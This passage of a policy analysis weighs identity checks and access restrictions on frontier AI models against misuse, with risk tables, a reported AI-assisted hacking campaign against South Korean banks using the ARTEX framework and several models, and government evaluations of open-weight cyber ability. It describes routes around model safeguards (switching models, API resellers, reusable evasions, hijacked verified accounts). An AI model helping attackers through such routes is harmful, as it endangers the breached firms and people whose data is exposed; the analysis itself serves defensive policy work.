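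| Open | 9,990 | $10 million | 99.995% |
| Open, with 90% fewer successes | 999 | $1 million | 63% |
| Verified, ordinary safeguards, 1% hijacked | 2 | $2,000 | 0.2% |
| Verified, looser safeguards, 1% hijacked | 69 | $69,000 | 7% |
| Verified, looser safeguards, 0.01% hijacked | 0.8 | $800 | 0.08% |

The 90% reduction that solved most of the open service's fraud problem still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not. The verified service with ordinary safeguards has a much lower yearly chance, 0.2%, but if a catastrophe kills 10,000 people, that is still an average of 20 deaths a year from a product with 10,000 users. If the harm were a pandemic that killed millions, even a yearly chance of 0.08% would be alarming and could make a small, carefully vetted service too dangerous to run.

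In practice, a provider would use much stronger safeguards against requests that could lead to mass deaths than against requests for fraudulent letters. If s were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 100 hijackers would produce about 0.02 successes a year instead of two, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 1 in 50,000. The risk would rise again if the provider loosened these safeguards for trusted users, or if a hijacker had a reusable evasion from another service.

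Clymer and colleagues write that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests could cause great harm. The case relies on the developer having time to notice a problem and respond, but an attacker might need only one answer. It is also harder to make when there are many routes to the same kind of harm, because testers may miss one. The paper leaves open how to handle threats that unfold too quickly for a response. For those, the provider would have to keep the number of successful attacks very close to zero from the start, or withhold the ability.

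### Attackers who go elsewhere

A provider's own records can make an identity check look far more useful than it is to the rest of the world. Suppose that the open service closes and only the verified one remains. The provider would see successful attackers fall from 9,990 to about two. But the 10,000 people who wanted to misuse the service still exist, and many will look for another model. The share of the harm that closing the service really prevents is

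**1 − (share of attackers who switch × harm each does elsewhere, relative to before)**

If 80% of the people misusing the service switch to an alternative that lets them do 90% as much harm, and the rest stop, the total harm they do falls by only 28%. If the alternative lets them do only 20% as much harm, the total falls by 84%.

Recent cyberattacks suggest that switching is easy for ordinary hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, originally designed for authorised security tests, let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack.

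The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get, but were doing so faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. These frameworks also generate a lot of noticeable activity on a network, so defenders can easily detect them for now.

Identity checks can't prevent misuse of downloaded models. Resellers, however, usually need someone's account to get access, so some of the misuse that seems to have moved elsewhere may be returning through a customer the provider believes it has identified. Better account security and better linking of related accounts would still help against resellers.

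The framework that most concerned the NCSC was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published this year. It connects to separate AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Its page carries a warning not to use it against real systems, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces the infrastructure behind a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial firms in late September and early October. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash and used it to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran some sessions on Zhipu AI's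 GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

CrowdStrike's evidence included requests for Claude to help find Telegram groups that trade stolen Korean data. In another session, the user asked for a CV that included an age, a Telegram account and a town in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, and concluded with moderate confidence that the person speaks Chinese and wanted money. AsiaOne noted that a man who answered a phone number in the report told a reporter he knew nothing about the matter.

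An identity check on Claude alone probably wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the attacker was already using models from at least three other companies, and the main hacking tool relied on one of those. A check might have made it easier to identify the attacker, though the CV provided much of the information needed to do that.

The attacker did considerable damage for someone whom CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described as relatively unskilled. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, though more than one person may have been responsible.

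Cases like this one can't show how many attackers switch models, because investigators see the people who found a working combination of tools but miss those who gave up after losing access to one model.

### When the restricted model is well ahead

Uren thinks restricting access to models has become "an unwinnable battle". In his view, the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own computer. He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Claude Mythos 5 on their desk, and to concentrate on making their own and companies' systems more secure.

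He is probably right about routine hacking, but his argument is weaker for abilities that only a few restricted models have. Restricting access to one service helps more when the alternatives are further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares downloadable models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short security tasks, the downloadable GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

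Lower prices make downloadable models more attractive to attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Safeguards rarely hindered the testers.

A newer estimate suggests that the gap has not closed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. The two estimates use different tests, so we can't conclude from them that the gap has grown.

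Averages also hide larger differences on the hardest tasks. In July, British and American government testers assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a test of developing complete exploits for known flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive work, so the limit on a would-be attacker was the model's ability.

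The lead can be widest just after a breakthrough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on this network, but anyone denied access to the Astra models' full abilities would probably struggle to find a good substitute today.

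Suppose restricting such a model prevents 84% of the potential harm for six months, until a downloadable model catches up, and 28% after that. Over two years, it prevents 42% on average. The benefit could last longer if the provider keeps releasing better models, because the newest abilities would always be restricted for a while. It could also last longer if defenders use the delay to fix the flaws the model finds before everyone else gets a similar model.

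AISI calls this delay "preparation time", and its value depends on what defenders do with it. The NCSC said organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following standard security practice. In South Korea, the attacker got in through a loan enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a system for employees' mobile work at another. Early access to a better model would have helped the banks only if they had tested those systems as well as their central ones.
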